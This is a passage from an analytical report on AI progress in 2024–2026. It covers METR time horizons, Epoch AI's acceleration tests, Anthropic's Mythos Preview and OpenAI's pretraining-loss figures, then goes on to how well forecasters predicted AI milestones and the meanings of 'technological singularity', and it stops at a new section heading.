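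Suppose a model completes 90% of the tasks that take people 15 minutes, 75% of the one-hour tasks, 50% of the four-hour tasks and 25% of the 16-hour tasks. Its time horizon is four hours because it completes half of the tasks that take people that long. The model itself may finish those tasks in minutes, but it fails too many of them to be relied on for four-hour jobs. Its success rate would reach 80% only on tasks that take people about 40 minutes or less.

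### Epoch AI's test of four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on its general index, its mathematics index, METR's time horizon and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems that models solve by writing code. Epoch took the logarithm of the time horizon so that steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure: a straight line, a pair of separate lines for reasoning models and the rest, a line that could bend once, and five curves that steepen continuously. Those five ranged from one that accelerates very slowly to a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date.

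A flexible curve can usually fit past data better than a straight line, even when it is useless for forecasting. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve only to models released up to a certain date and used it to predict scores over the following six months. It then added the next model and repeated the process, and chose the curve with the smallest average error. The researchers also removed results one at a time to check whether that choice depended on a single model.

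The general index, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. The pair of separate lines gave the best forecasts for all three. Reasoning models, which write out their working at length before answering, started above the older line and then improved two to three times as fast. By this test, their arrival in 2024 brought both a jump in level and faster progress.

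Several of the steepening curves forecast almost as well, so we can't tell from the test whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up. We also can't isolate the cause, because within a few months developers began using more compute on each answer and relied much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score.

On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best forecasts. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on working under such limits. But WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

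The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Progress on work that takes judgement may not have sped up as much. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

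After reasoning models arrived, the general index climbed fairly evenly. Epoch AI's scores for record-setting models rose from 144.6 in March 2025 to 158.6 in March 2026, or about 15 points a year. The biggest jump came in April 2025 with OpenAI's o3, which was about six weeks ahead of that trend. The error range on a typical score is nearly four points wide, or about three months of progress, so even that jump may be noise.

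### From seven months to under four

METR's time horizon is the best-known evidence that the pace has changed. In March 2025, METR found that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, and its researchers predicted from this that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month (recounted in Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026). In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which meant that yearly growth had risen from a factor of 3.3 to a factor of 10.

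The pace may not have doubled between those two reports, because the seven-month figure is an average over six years. By early 2026, people who looked only at models since 2024 had already found growth of about ten times a year, the same as METR's November figure. One lasting speed-up around 2024 would explain both numbers without further acceleration in 2026.

The time horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours for the public models of November 2026. That is nearly five doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months, although METR replaced many of the tasks with harder ones during that period.

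### How big a jump was Mythos Preview?

Mythos Preview is the closest recent parallel to AlphaGo. A single company, Anthropic, had it and did not release it to the general public. It was much stronger than Anthropic's previous best model, and its skill at hacking alarmed many people.

Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch AI's index, which includes private benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, the company released a smaller model, Claude Opus 4.7, and compared both with a trend line through its eight earlier record-setting models. The line rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it.

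We can put this through the formula used for Go. On Anthropic's chart, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February 2026, and Mythos Preview scored about 161 two months (0.17 years) later:

years ahead = (161 − 153) ÷ 13.6 − 0.17 = 0.42

Dividing the 5.8 points by 13.6 gives almost the same answer, 0.43 years, or about five months. The same formula puts the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui five to six years ahead of the previous best program. AlphaGo Zero was roughly ten years ahead of the old trend.

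The comparison somewhat understates Mythos Preview, because AI was improving so quickly by 2026 that five months was a substantial lead. If the index and the time horizon move together, a model five months ahead could manage tasks 1.6 times as long as expected under METR's old doubling time, or 2.6 times as long under the new one. Still, a lead of this size isn't comparable to the jump from amateur Go to beating the European champion.

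METR's time horizon estimates show no jump, but they do not rule one out. Opus 4.6 had scored about 12 hours, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would raise that to about 18 hours by April. METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a very wide error range. METR could give only a lower limit because it had too few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, may have been the bigger jump. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on figures Anthropic published in December, gives o1 a score of 142.5 on Anthropic's index. Claude 3.6 Sonnet, released about six weeks before the full version of o1, scored 132.9. At 13.6 points a year, o1 was seven months ahead of the trend. If progress before reasoning models was only half as fast, o1 was about 15 months ahead. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and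 OpenAI's in their public one, so the true gap may have been larger.

### After Mythos Preview

Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above the old line, which Anthropic considered within normal error. Whatever made Mythos Preview so strong had not yet improved the company's smaller models. An outsider might have concluded that Mythos Preview was a one-off, the result of building a larger class of model, and that progress would continue at the old rate.

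Later models did not stay about five months ahead of the old trend line, as they would have if Mythos Preview had been only a jump in level. The next table extends that line from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 140.5 in February 2025, and compares it with the scores that 机器之心 reports for later models. The row for Mythos Preview uses Anthropic's calculation from April.

| Model | Date | Score | Points above the old line | Months ahead |
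|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | About 161 | 6 | 5 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 169.9 | 11 | 10 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 174.6 | 14 | 12 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 177.4 | 15 | 14 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 186.3 | 22 | 19 |

The lead nearly quadrupled in seven months, so the slope must have changed too, as it did in Go after AlphaGo's first jump. Anthropic may have recalculated the index between April and December, which would make the first row less comparable with the others.

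METR reached a similar conclusion with access to Anthropic's internal data. Its estimate, summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Readers can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

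More than one trend fits the public part of the chart. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew it with different trend lines and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, matched the points quite well. The user warned that the error bars are very big and the pattern might be noise.

Another LessWrong user, nostalgebraist, doubts that AI as a whole has sped up twice. A late 2026 post in the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) split Epoch AI's index by company and found that each company's progress roughly doubled in speed once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. If both doublings had applied to AI as a whole, the best models would now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't. On this reading, Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. That fits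 the company-level data better than two general accelerations do, but there are too few models per company for a strong test.

### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

Developers can also track a model's loss at the end of pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning. Loss measures the model's error in predicting text. Companies had kept these figures secret, but on 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most other training methods harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict.

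OpenAI measured the loss of several models on a fixed sample of its own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%.

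Most of the recent fall in pretraining loss happened within a year. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined lines to OpenAI's figures, excluding an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

This is a change of pace in its purest form, since the lines meet and no single model stands far above the rest. Yet nine months at the new rate put OpenAI a long way ahead of the old trend:

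years ahead = (0.156 − 0.022) × 0.75 ÷ 0.022 = 4.6

That is close to AlphaGo's lead when it beat Fan Hui, but only because the old trend line was nearly flat. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though they came out almost three years apart. If OpenAI neglected pretraining in those years, some of the later fall was OpenAI catching up.

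OpenAI's models became far more capable while their loss barely moved. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Figures that 机器之心 took from his charts illustrate this.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
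|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text but only the third most capable. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) tries to measure this kind of improvement, without a change in loss, among reasoning models that anyone can download. With pretraining loss held constant, the models' index scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best such models, with a range of 35 to 75%.

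The two accelerations seem to have different causes. In 2024, capabilities began improving faster while pretraining loss hardly changed. In 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss began improving seven times as fast, but Epoch AI's capabilities index showed no acceleration of that size, as METR also noted.

The change is milder in Anthropic's own losses. They fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 in March 2023 to Mythos Preview, then roughly twice as fast, by about 0.043 a year, up to the unreleased model of November 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI measured their losses on different text, so we can compare the factor by which each company's rate of decline changed, but not the losses themselves.

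OpenAI's sevenfold figure may also be inflated. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI didn't correct for changes in how its models divide text into tokens, which affects the loss per token. But that change came with GPT-4o, so it can't explain a break in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected the shape of the graph was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI has acknowledged that its sample of test code is small.

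### Easy tests, few models and arbitrary units

METR has struggled to find tasks hard enough for new models. It added longer ones in January 2026, but its *Progress Report* (2026) soon described even the expanded set as nearly saturated. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that METR had few very long tasks, and for many of them had guessed how long a person would need instead of timing someone. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, April 2026) warned that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. The new tasks behind the November figures have eased the problem for now.

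These errors matter much more for detecting a jump than for detecting a change of pace. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with the uncertainty in human times included. A systematic error in those times could move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because multiplying all the horizons by the same amount doesn't change their growth rate. An error that grows with task length could still distort the doubling time. This could happen if the people METR timed on harder tasks were more skilled, for example, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

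With few models, an estimate of how much progress has sped up can depend on where the analyst places the break in the trend. Anthropic calculated that, by the time of Mythos Preview, its progress was 1.86 times as fast as before if the break came at Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it came at Opus 4.6, the next model in the series. The slope behind the higher figure depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview.

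A capability index also has no natural unit. A ten-point gain may separate failing school exams from passing them at one level, and one kind of expert work from another at a higher level, and nobody can say whether those gains are equal. dprkay suggests that index scores may tend to form straight lines because people keep writing new benchmarks to suit the latest models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, prefers AI companies' revenue as a measure because it is harder to game.

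Human working time is a more natural unit, but METR's tasks are tidier than most work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from index scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would imply. If that continues, the pace of progress will have changed more on benchmarks than in useful work.

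Public releases can also make progress look more abrupt than it is. Anthropic's unreleased model of November 2026 scored 6.9 points more than Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. If Anthropic released it next, the public would see a jump larger than the amount by which Mythos Preview exceeded its trend. Anthropic's staff had already seen an unreleased model score 181.8 in September, so for them the last step was only 4.5 points. DeepMind's secrecy had the same effect in January 2016, when the public learned in one day about several months of work on AlphaGo.

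### Which measures changed pace, and which jumped?

| Measure | Change of pace | Jump in level |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | Two to three times as fast for reasoning models | Yes, when reasoning models arrived |
| METR's time horizon | Doubling time fell from 7 months to 3.6 | Yes in Epoch AI's test; none visible at Mythos Preview |
| Mathematics index | Two to three times as fast for reasoning models | Yes, when reasoning models arrived |
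| WeirdML | None detected | None detected |
| Anthropic's index | About twice as fast since late 2025 | Mythos Preview, about five months |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | About seven times as fast since February 2026 | None |

The time horizon is the strongest evidence for a change of pace, because even large errors in the individual scores would not change its slope much. OpenAI's loss changed most sharply, but it comes from one company's small test set and leaves out reinforcement learning. The case for a jump at Mythos Preview depends on one model and one company's index. Even if the model was twice as far above the trend as Anthropic reported, it was less than a year ahead.

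## How well were the AI milestones of 2025 and 2026 forecast?

Most people who made numerical forecasts of AI progress between 2021 and 2025 underestimated it. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about world politics. AI experts were closer but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Many of these forecasts included explicit probabilities and rules for judging the outcome, which the Go forecasts mostly lacked.

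### A tournament from 2022

Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. By mid-2025 the organisers could score 38 of its 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
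|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But better language models raised all four results, so a single mistake about how fast those models would improve could have caused every miss.

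The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper by 2024 than it did. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about a thirtieth of what the superforecasters expected and a sixtieth of what the experts expected. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about AI and both these technologies, so their better record on AI may be partly due to optimism, not just knowledge. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

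Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. This is weaker support for extrapolating AI trends than it sounds, because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't occur.

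### Firsts in mathematics

Christiano and Yudkowsky had also given odds on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, written after an exchange in November 2021, Christiano (2022) put 8% on an AI winning gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, and they bet only their reputations.

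Under Christiano's terms, the developers had to build the system before the contest and couldn't adjust it after seeing the problems. The system had to work within the human time limit of four and a half hours on each of two days, and got no credit for partly correct answers. Yudkowsky's wording required only that the technical capability exist by the end of 2025.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the model worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, and Christiano conceded.

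He had proposed scoring the result in bits, where one bit means that an observer should double the odds in favour of one forecaster's view:

credit to Yudkowsky if AI won gold = log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit

credit to Christiano if it didn't = log₂(0.92 / 0.84) = 0.13 bits

One bit is little evidence, and Christiano thought it would be reasonable to update by even less, since neither man had studied the question carefully. Both had considered a gold medal unlikely. Christiano had also put a 4% chance on an AI solving the hardest problem, which no system did in 2025.

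He explained the miss in the comments on a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. At first he had thought 2025 was out of reach, and he raised his estimate only after looking at past problems and medal cutoffs. He called this a classic case of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field. But he also said public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He had imagined a traditional theorem prover getting lucky in an easy year, and had thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems.

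Soon after Christiano's post, one trader bet the market's price down from 58% to 40%, which was far above either man's estimate. A DeepMind system reached silver standard in July 2024, and by early 2025 the price was above 80%. It had fallen to about 45% by mid-July, just before the gold. The market used play money, and traders disagreed partly about its terms, so these prices are only a rough guide to what people believed about the technology.

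Researchers' forecasts were much further off for famous unsolved problems. In December 2024, over 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey that asked when AI would solve one, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier, although formally validating the result could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027, partly because he expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

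Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few forecasters who came close. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes him as expecting world-class AI mathematicians within about a year. The AI critic Gary Marcus called such a forecast "pure fantasy".

### FrontierMath and other scores

Forecasters can at least extrapolate from benchmark scores. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. The best score was 2% until December 2024, when OpenAI announced that o3 had reached 24%. Around that time, 421 people filled in a survey by the publication AI Digest. Many of them were early in AI careers and expected rapid progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what had happened by the end of 2025.

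| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to software | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
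| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, with errors in both directions. Among people who explained their low forecasts on Cybench, some had not extended the existing trend, and others thought companies would hesitate to publish high hacking scores, which is a guess about what companies would disclose rather than what their models could do.

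Later forecasters with more evidence did worse on FrontierMath. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Todd in August 2025 joined a panel that included more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. He predicted that AI would score 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and was more optimistic than most of the panel. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

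The jump with o3 had happened months earlier, so it can't explain this miss. Todd's forecast was only eight points above the score OpenAI had already announced. He blames part of the error on misreading the scale. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it as equal to 10% to 12%.

This rule can't hold near 100%, so odds are a better measure there. The odds of a correct answer were 1 to 49 at a score of 2%, about 1 to 3 at 24%, 2 to 3 at 40% and nearly 16 to 1 at 94%. They grew 15-fold with o3, roughly doubled over the next year, and then grew more than 20-fold in nine months. Starting from 24% and doubling the odds every year gives 56% for the end of 2026. A forecaster needed only to pay attention to this modest trend to predict 56% instead of 32%. The rest of the error arose because progress was much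 faster in 2026 than in 2025.

On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, Todd forecast that AI would score 23% by the end of 2026, but it scored 53% by the end of 2025. He did better on METR's time horizon. Most forecasters expected AI to manage three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but it did so by April. Todd's forecast of six hours still looked about right in October.

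### Why revenue forecasts were too low

The AI Digest respondents underestimated revenue by nearly half, and only part of the error came from bad data. The survey based its starting figure on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, whereas Epoch AI puts the December total for OpenAI and Anthropic at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have expected revenue to grow two- to threefold a year, which would have meant $13 billion to $19 billion even from the corrected figure.

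They might have done better by treating the companies separately. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, according to Todd. Starting from $5.5 billion and $0.9 billion at the end of 2024, one more year at those rates gives

5.5 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 + 9 = $28 billion

The result was $30.4 billion, including xAI. Total growth speeds up in this calculation, although neither company's growth rate changes, because the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of the total. The same thing happened in Go when a new method overtook an old one. These growth rates are easier to choose with hindsight, and extending them to July 2026 gives only about $70 billion, while the two companies had reached $100 billion. Superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of that year.

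Forecasts for the wider economy were closer. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

### Forecasts that came too early

Some well-known predictions failed because progress was slower than forecast. Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei that it would write 90% of code by then, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks all three as missed. Of the five forecasts it had settled by September 2026, only the one about Olympiad gold came true.

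That seems to contradict Todd's view that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, but the ledger records whether an event happened by its deadline, while Todd measures how late it was. He suggests that things leaders promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months, so a forecast that missed its deadline could still be a useful guide to timing. Neither source is a fair sample of what leaders believed, since the ledger deliberately collects the loudest predictions.

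*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress published in 2025, was also too early overall. Its authors later found that events had moved 70 to 90% as quickly as in the scenario, and Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts. However, it underestimated AI revenue. In the scenario, the largest AI company was bringing in $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was actually bringing in about $65 billion.

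### Did experts or superforecasters do better?

The evidence mostly suggests that people who know the field forecast AI progress better. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews contests that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters in the first contest expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57% in a year, and it reached 68%. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. A public crowd on Metaculus did about as well as Steinhardt, so expertise wasn't essential.

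Forecasters also differed widely within each group. The median superforecaster on Todd's panel expected low scores on LiveCodeBench Pro's hardest problems, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a quarter of the superforecasters predicted at least 60% by 2030. A forecaster's own record on AI questions may be a better guide to whether to trust them than their profession.

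The election forecaster Nate Silver and the economist Tyler Cowen disagreed about how soon AI would match the best human forecasters. Silver gave it 10 to 15 years and Cowen one or two (Forecasting Research Institute, *How well can large language models predict the future*). In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably matched skilled forecasters on its benchmark (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). In a separate contest that summer, a team of professionals beat a team of AI systems by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points a year earlier (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Chance could easily explain the 2026 gap. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system, so Cowen's forecast was close but may not have fully come true.

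### Errors in the same direction

Some Go forecasts expected progress too early and others too late, while most of the recent forecasts that were wrong about what AI can do expected progress to be slower than it was. Part of the reason is that forecasters didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd recalls that this was still unclear in early 2025, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old pace and the new one.

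If a measure doubled every seven months on the old trend and every four months on the new one, it would grow sixfold over 18 months at the old pace and 23-fold at the new. A forecaster who can't tell which pace will hold might sensibly predict 12-fold growth, and would be wrong by a factor of about two either way. If the same pace drives many measures, nearly all of that person's forecasts will be too low, or nearly all too high. A run of misses in one direction is therefore weak evidence of bias, but it does show that a range such as 10- to 14-fold was far too narrow, since it should have included both six and 23.

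This explanation doesn't account for every error. Todd's FrontierMath forecast was too low even for the slower trend, and Silver's estimate made little allowance for how fast AI forecasters were improving. For the Olympiad and the Millennium problem, there was hardly any trend to ignore. Christiano said so in advance, and added that companies had invested little in theorem proving. As with Go, much depended on whether a rich laboratory would try.

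Forecasters can make that dependence explicit by separately estimating the chance that anyone seriously attempts a milestone and the chance that such an attempt would succeed. If these are 20% and 40%, the overall chance is 8%. When a large company announces a project, the forecast should rise to 40% at once, even if the technology hasn't changed.

Forecasts also go out of date quickly. Todd had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025, and his predictions became more accurate. His panel answers new questions every month, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, none of the original questions was repeated until the eighth round, about a year after it was first asked. A measure that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year.

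## Do rapid advances on many fronts at once amount to a singularity?

Most forecasters underestimated the recent speed-up in AI, which brought major results in several fields within weeks of one another in autumn 2026. Whether this amounts to a singularity depends on which of three things the word means. If it means accelerating change, AI and the fields that benefit most from it qualify, but technology as a whole doesn't. If it means a point past which prediction fails, we don't seem to have reached it, because forecasts a year ahead are still often useful. If it means a runaway loop in which AI improves itself, the loop may have started, since AI has begun to speed up AI research, but nobody knows whether it can sustain itself.

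### Three meanings of the word

In a 1958 tribute to the mathematician John von Neumann, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about how ever faster technological progress seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge (1993) quotes this passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and remarks that von Neumann apparently meant ordinary progress, not superhuman minds. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea of accelerating change in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which argues that technology improves exponentially because people use each generation of tools to build the next. The best evidence for this kind of singularity would be rising rates of improvement in many technologies that don't depend on one another. Steady rates, or an acceleration confined to one industry, would count against it.

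Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used "singularity" for a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He expected people to create greater-than-human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought nobody could foresee what such minds would do next. If he was right and the point is near, well-informed forecasts should start to fail over shorter and shorter periods. Vinge also said that if no singularity were coming, computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers couldn't automate the design of ever more complex machines, but hardware kept improving.

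The third meaning comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought people would probably build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000. If AI did more and more of the research on AI, and each improvement brought the next one sooner even without more chips or staff, that would be evidence for an explosion. It would be evidence against one if AI did most of the research and progress still slowed because the remaining improvements were harder to find.

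In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) distinguishes between automating AI research, building AI that far exceeds human ability, and transforming the wider world. Laboratories could automate AI research without the other two following quickly.

### Growth that reaches infinity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite or undefined. Exponential growth never reaches one. The quantity, x, grows at a rate proportional to its size:

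dx/dt = kx, which gives x = x₀e^(kt)

Every doubling takes the same time, about 0.69/k. In hyperbolic growth, the rate is proportional to the square of the size:

dx/dt = kx², which gives x = x₀ / (1 − kx₀t)

The denominator of this fraction reaches zero when t = 1/(kx₀), so x becomes infinite at a definite date. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In the next table, both quantities start at 1 and initially grow at 10% a year.

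| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.7 | Infinite |

Doubling times don't have to halve for this to happen. Suppose the first doubling takes 3.6 months, the latest figure for AI time horizons from Kinniment and colleagues, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Then infinitely many doublings fit into three years:

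3.6 + 3.24 + 2.92 + … = 3.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 36 months

This calculation is not a forecast, because it depends heavily on the 10% figure, which nobody has measured. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the date would be six years away, and at 1% it would be 30 years away. If the doubling time stayed constant, there would be no such date. The 36-month curve also reaches absurd values well before it becomes infinite. Starting from a time horizon of 27 hours, 50 doublings would take just under 36 months and give a horizon about 250 times the age of the universe.

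We can't tell from existing data whether each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time horizon has doubled only about five times since March 2025. With 10% shrinkage, the fifth doubling would take about a third less time than the first, and METR's wide error ranges could easily hide that difference. Epoch AI had the same problem when it compared straight lines with steepening curves, because some of the curves forecast almost as well as the lines.

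A hyperbola can fit decades of real acceleration without showing what will stop it, as happened with ship sizes. British warships grew roughly hyperbolically until the 1860s, and the trend implied infinitely large ships by the end of that decade. But the Great Eastern, launched in 1858, was about as large as anyone could use. When it hit a rock, the gash was hard to repair because the ship was too big for the usual methods. By many measures, it apparently took about 40 years for anyone to build a larger ship.

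World population is another example. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. The date in the title is when their hyperbolic curve for world population reached infinity. Population growth began to slow within about a decade, and on that date the world had a little over eight billion people.

### Three games, one method

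Several breakthroughs at once look like stronger evidence than one. How much stronger depends on whether they have separate causes.

In December 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero had used one method to beat leading programs at chess, shogi and Go. It learned each game separately, in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, the shogi program Elmo after less than two, and the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol after eight. Training was this fast partly because DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the games.

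Suppose an observer in 2016 had given each of these results a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2017. If the three were independent, the chance of all three would be 1 in 1,000. If one method would succeed at all three games or none, the chance would be 1 in 10. In that case, someone who counted three separate surprises would have exaggerated the evidence a hundredfold.

After AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's method might still have relied on something peculiar to Go. AlphaZero's success at chess and shogi made that much less likely. Success on several fronts is good evidence that a method is general, even when it adds little evidence that progress has sped up.

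### What moved together in autumn 2026

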